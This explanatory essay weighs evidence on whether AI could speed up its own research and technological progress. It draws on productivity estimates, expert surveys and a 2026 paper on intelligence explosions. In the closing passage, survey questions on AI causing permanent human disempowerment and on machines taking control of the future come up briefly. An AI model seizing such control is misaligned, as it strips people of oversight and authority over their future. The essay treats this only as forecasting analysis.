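That is roughly 15 per cent per point, or nearly 17 per cent with compounding. Cunningham and colleagues then estimated the actual gain by comparing Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. At that time, studies had found no clear benefit from AI for engineers. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, well below the threshold, and the true gain is probably lower because people tend to overestimate such benefits.

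METR's randomised trial, published later, gives a similar result. In Epoch's September data, Fable 5 scores 7.5 points more than Opus 4.6, so a 1.8-fold gain works out to about 8 per cent per point. At that rate, better AI still helps to build its successor, but the effect fades unless companies keep adding people and chips.

The comparison depends heavily on the first step. Cunningham and colleagues list several published estimates of how fast AI software becomes more efficient. The table varies only the efficiency estimate and keeps the growth of research effort at threefold a year.

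| Yearly growth in software efficiency | Gain in research productivity needed per point |
|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 18% |
| 3-fold (their choice) | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 13% |
| 10-fold | 7% |

With tenfold growth, the observed 9 per cent would be enough to meet the threshold. Research effort may also have grown faster than assumed, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run coding models grew 100-fold in the first half of 2026.

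An average over more than a year also hides recent change. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising, so acceleration could become self-sustaining soon. The employees' estimates would support this if the estimates were reliable. If productivity doubled between two models, that would meet the threshold as long as the newer model scored less than 4.5 points higher. Anthropic has not published the scores needed to check this.

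Crossing the threshold once would not guarantee lasting acceleration either. AI may help most with narrow improvements that are easy to test, such as making existing programs run faster. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed. The result could be a burst of growth that ends when such improvements run out, unless AI can by then make harder ones too.

### Code, firms and power

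Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised the activity of programmers outside the AI companies by up to 180 per cent but the number of software releases by only 30 per cent, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. Downloads did not rise to match. Programmers may have spent the extra effort on minor changes, or testing and approval may have delayed releases. Some of the new code could also prove useful later, and the number of releases does not measure how much each program improved. On these figures, though, measuring technological change by the amount of code would greatly exaggerate it.

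The share of American firms that use AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to Census Bureau surveys. The consultancy McKinsey found in *The state of AI in 2026* that 40 per cent of companies with over a billion dollars in revenue were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. Yet the share of companies that reported any effect on profits stayed at 37 per cent.

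Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by a total of 1.4 per cent over the next three years, or about half a percentage point a year. The eventual effect could still be large, because executives may not notice small gains and firms took decades to reorganise around electric motors. But the results do mean that a large acceleration inside an AI company had not yet led to one in the economy.

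AI companies have also been adding chips very quickly, which makes it difficult to know how research would progress without that growth. The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year. Three more years at that pace would multiply it by 36, though shortages of electricity or money could prevent that. Research needs many of these chips for experiments. By one estimate, OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research computing in 2024 for work other than final training runs. If the benefits of new methods appear only in large models, thinking of methods faster will not remove the need for more chips.

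METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress at Anthropic over the following 12 months, but it had little confidence in that judgement. Some limits on progress come from outside the laboratories. In the United States, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. If enough communities blocked such projects, a shortage of computing power could slow research while the rest of society carried on as before.

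## What experts expect after human-level machine intelligence

One way to estimate how fast technology would change after human-level machine intelligence is to ask people who know the field, since neither measurements of present AI nor growth models with untested assumptions can settle the question. The fullest results come from the *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the third in a series that the research group AI Impacts began in 2016.

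### A tenfold speed-up

AI Impacts defines high-level machine intelligence as existing when unaided machines "can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This includes physical work, so machines that matched people only at thinking would not qualify. Participants assumed that such machines would exist at some point, then estimated the chance that global technological improvement would dramatically speed up as a result, for example by a factor of ten, within two years and within thirty years of that point.

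| Round | Recruited from | Replies | Response rate | Median chance within 2 years | Median chance within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 conferences | 352 | 21% | 20% | 80% |
| 2022 | 2 conferences | 738 | 17% | 20% | 80% |
| 2023 | 6 conferences and journals | 2,778 | 15% | 20% | 80% |

Only some participants in each round saw this question, including 298 in 2023. The medians did not change between 2016 and 2023, although ChatGPT was released in between. Individual answers varied widely, and in 2016 the middle half of those for the two-year horizon ranged from 5 to 50 per cent.

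A fourth round of the survey went out in December 2024, and its results appeared in September 2026. According to a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), 2,052 of the 19,874 researchers invited replied (about 10 per cent), and the analysis covers 1,580 of them. The article reports their views on dates and risks but gives no figures for a speed-up in technological change.

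The gap between the two-year and thirty-year answers makes sense. AI Impacts told participants to consider what is feasible, not what people have adopted, so both periods start when someone could build such machines. Two years later there might still be few of them, and they would need laboratories and factories to work in.

The answers support the first claim, that human-level machines would raise the rate of technological change. They are much weaker evidence on whether the rate would keep rising, because respondents would give a high probability whether they expected a single jump, a climb over thirty years or a brief peak.

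Another 299 participants judged the argument that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, their improvements will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI, and that this feedback loop could make progress more than ten times faster within five years. In 2023, 29 per cent thought the argument likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, 24 per cent gave it about even odds, and 47 per cent thought it unlikely or quite unlikely, even though the word "could" makes it easier to accept. Someone can agree that the loop could do this and still expect a bottleneck to prevent it.

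A third group estimated the chance of machines "vastly better than humans at all professions". Their medians were 10 per cent within two years and 60 per cent within thirty, lower than the medians for the technological speed-up. Perhaps some researchers expect large numbers of merely human-level machines to cause most of the speed-up, as in Bostrom's argument about copying minds. But different people answered the two questions, so the gap may mean little.

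### The September 2026 paper

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) makes a more detailed case. The 22 researchers who wrote it include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They define an intelligence explosion as AI speeding up its own progress so much that advances that would have taken years take months or less. They focus on software improvements because a company can use them almost immediately.

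Chan and colleagues start by estimating the size of the AI workforce. OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day, and AI models use about 500,000 tokens on a research task that would take a person a full working day. If expert-level AI needed no more computing power than present models, one company could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for this estimate being ten times too high or too low.

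They then calculate how quickly AI progress would speed up if machines did all the research. Averaging Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three fields of AI gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, for a returns ratio of about 1.4. Software efficiency now doubles about every 4.5 months. With these values, each doubling would take 76 per cent as long as the one before. After about 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast, so a year's worth of progress at the present pace would take five weeks.

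A λ of 1.40 is hard to believe, because it means that doubling the number of researchers makes discoveries come 2.6 times as fast. Chan and colleagues themselves expect extra researchers to duplicate some of each other's work. If the returns ratio stays the same, the tenfold speed-up takes 23 months with a λ of 1 and about three years with a λ of 0.6.

The equation also breaks down soon after progress becomes ten times as fast. At that point a doubling takes two weeks, and the equation gives infinite progress less than two months later. Long training runs currently take three months or more. Unless AI can improve without them, they would hold progress back before it became ten times as fast.

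Chan and colleagues do not claim that an explosion is certain. They attach several conditions, and the evidence on most of them is thin.

| Condition for a software explosion | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The returns ratio stays above 1 | Central estimates are above 1, but two of the three ranges extend well below it |
| Experiments do not need ever more computing power | Mixed; if they must grow in step with the largest training runs, limited data suggest that no explosion is possible |
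| AI can learn without more human data | Works in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check answers; harder in fields such as biology |
| Machines take over the hardest research tasks quickly enough | Indirect, from economic models |
| Long training runs do not hold everything up | No direct evidence |

They add that the estimates of the returns ratio may be too high, because computing power grew quickly during the years they cover and may account for some of the progress credited to better software. Other errors could push the ratio up, for instance if one brilliant AI researcher achieved more than any number of mediocre ones.

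According to a note at the end of the paper, the returns ratio "must eventually drop below 1" because AI progress will run into computational and physical limits. So even researchers who want governments to prepare urgently for an explosion expect it to fade without a collapse of civilisation. There may be plenty of room for improvement before AI reaches those limits. In the paper's main calculation, a tenfold speed-up needs software about 360 times better, and Forethought's rough estimate left room for a trillionfold improvement.

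They also concede that slow experiments, supply chains and regulation might keep superhuman AI from greatly speeding up technological progress in general. An intelligence explosion in their sense could therefore happen without the tenfold rise in the rate of technological improvement that AI Impacts asked about.

Some forecasters expect far less delay. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR saying that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". "Naively" is an important qualification, and Cotra also called for much more and better evidence.

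### Forecasters, economists and scientists

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, surveys a panel about AI every month. According to its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the panel includes AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and people with a strong forecasting record, so it draws on a wider range of knowledge than a survey of AI researchers.

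The median expert on the panel expected AI to rank as a "technology of the century" by 2040, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). Electricity is the obvious comparison. By Gordon's figures, American productivity grew nearly five times as fast from 1920 to 1970, when electricity and cars were transforming the economy, as it did in the decade to 2014. Returning to that earlier rate would be only about half of a tenfold rise, and growth would be no faster than it had been before. The forecast applies to whatever AI exists by 2040, which may fall short of human level.

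Economists have mostly used models to study growth after human-level AI. Business surveys usually cover the next few years. The executives who expected AI to raise their firms' productivity by about half a percentage point a year were thinking of AI they could soon buy, not machines that could do every job.

*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), an OpenAI study, found that 98 per cent of the scientists surveyed expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026), 250 people imagined an important discovery that would take ten years without AI and said whether it would come sooner with it. Someone who expected to save a few months would count among the 98 per cent. The study drew on academics enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for researchers, so it probably missed many who see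 little use in AI.

### How far to trust the answers

Small changes in wording can move forecasts by decades. In 2023 AI Impacts asked some participants when machines could do every task, and others when they could do every occupation. The forecasts reached even odds in 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, a gap of 69 years. Occupations consist of tasks, so the date for occupations should not be later. The gap was still 56 years in the 2024 round. Statistical choices also affect the dates. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* reanalysed the 2023 data, combining the two sets of answers, and arrived at 2073.

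The question about a tenfold speed-up had only one wording, so nobody knows how much a different wording would change the answers. The question doesn't define "dramatically", and participants had to decide what global technological improvement is and how to measure it. One participant might have thought of computer chips and another of medicine.

Readers can misunderstand a survey question as well. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported that experts gave a scenario of rapid AI progress by 2030 a 23 per cent chance. It later corrected *Introducing LEAP* to explain that the experts had predicted what share of the panel would later say this scenario came closest to the truth. An expert could expect 23 per cent of the panel to choose the rapid scenario while thinking it has almost no chance of being the right description.

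The results also depend on who replies. In 2023, researchers with more than 1,000 citations were 69 per cent as likely to take part as the average person contacted. Portfolio reports that the fourth round probably included too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences from which the survey recruits. This may have lowered its estimates of a speed-up. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers and found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than company staff. Company staff see unreleased models and internal results, but many also have money and reputations that depend on rapid progress.

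An older survey, Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, found a similar split. In 2012 and 2013 they asked several groups how likely superintelligence was within thirty years of human-level machines. The median answer was 75 per cent overall but 50 per cent among the most-cited AI researchers. Of the 100 researchers in that last group, 29 replied, though Müller and Bostrom had warned them that the results would reflect researchers' real views only "if we get nearly everybody to express their opinion".

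Even a perfect sample of AI researchers would lack some relevant expertise. They know how AI systems improve, but economists and engineers know more about the bottlenecks outside computing. Those groups, however, may know less about what the next AI models can do. The lack of outside expertise probably affects the two-year answer most, since that answer depends on how fast the rest of the economy could put the machines to use.

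Some past forecasts of AI progress were too fast and others too slow. The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. More recently, experts have underestimated how quickly AI's test scores would rise. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed.

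Businesses have expected the effects of AI too soon. McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* reports that 32 per cent of respondents in 2025 expected AI to reduce their workforce, but 14 per cent reported a reduction a year later. This evidence is limited, and it concerns jobs rather than technological progress. But if people tend to underestimate what AI can do and overestimate how soon it changes the world outside computers, the chance of a tenfold speed-up within two years may be lower than 20 per cent, even if human-level machines arrive early.

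### A later slowdown, and collapse

None of these surveys covered whether a speed-up would last or what might end it. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that 69.6 per cent of the 103 AI researchers in a small survey by the news site Cybernews thought that superintelligence would need a further technological breakthrough. If they are right, progress could stall at around human level until that breakthrough came, though human-level machines could help to find it.

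In the 2024 round, 34 per cent of researchers said they would feel most hopeful if AI progressed faster over the next five years, 34 per cent if it progressed more slowly, and 29 per cent if it kept its current speed. These answers show some support for deliberate restraint, but they do not measure whether researchers expect it to happen.

The AI Impacts surveys mostly exclude the possibility of collapse. Participants had to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption" when they estimated the date of high-level machine intelligence. Vinge similarly set catastrophes aside.

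Surveys cover disasters, but rarely any that would count as a collapse of civilisation. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a study in which 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10 per cent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. The study counted a loss of more than $100 billion, about a thousandth of the world's yearly output, as a catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute used a much higher threshold in the spring of 2026, when it asked about an AI disaster that kills at least a tenth of the world's population, as Insider.gr's *Bloomberg* reports. Even that might not cause a collapse, since the Black Death killed a far larger share of Europeans without causing a lasting loss of technology.

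The closest question is about human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" caused by AI. The median answer rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 10 per cent in the 2024 round. Wording matters here too, because in 2023 another group considered only disasters caused by people's inability to control AI and gave a median of 10 per cent. That was twice the median for the broader question, although a disaster from a narrower set of causes can't be more likely.

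The question also combines outcomes that would have opposite effects on technology. Technological change would stop if people died out and left no working machines, but it would continue, perhaps faster than before, if machines took control of the future from people and kept doing research.
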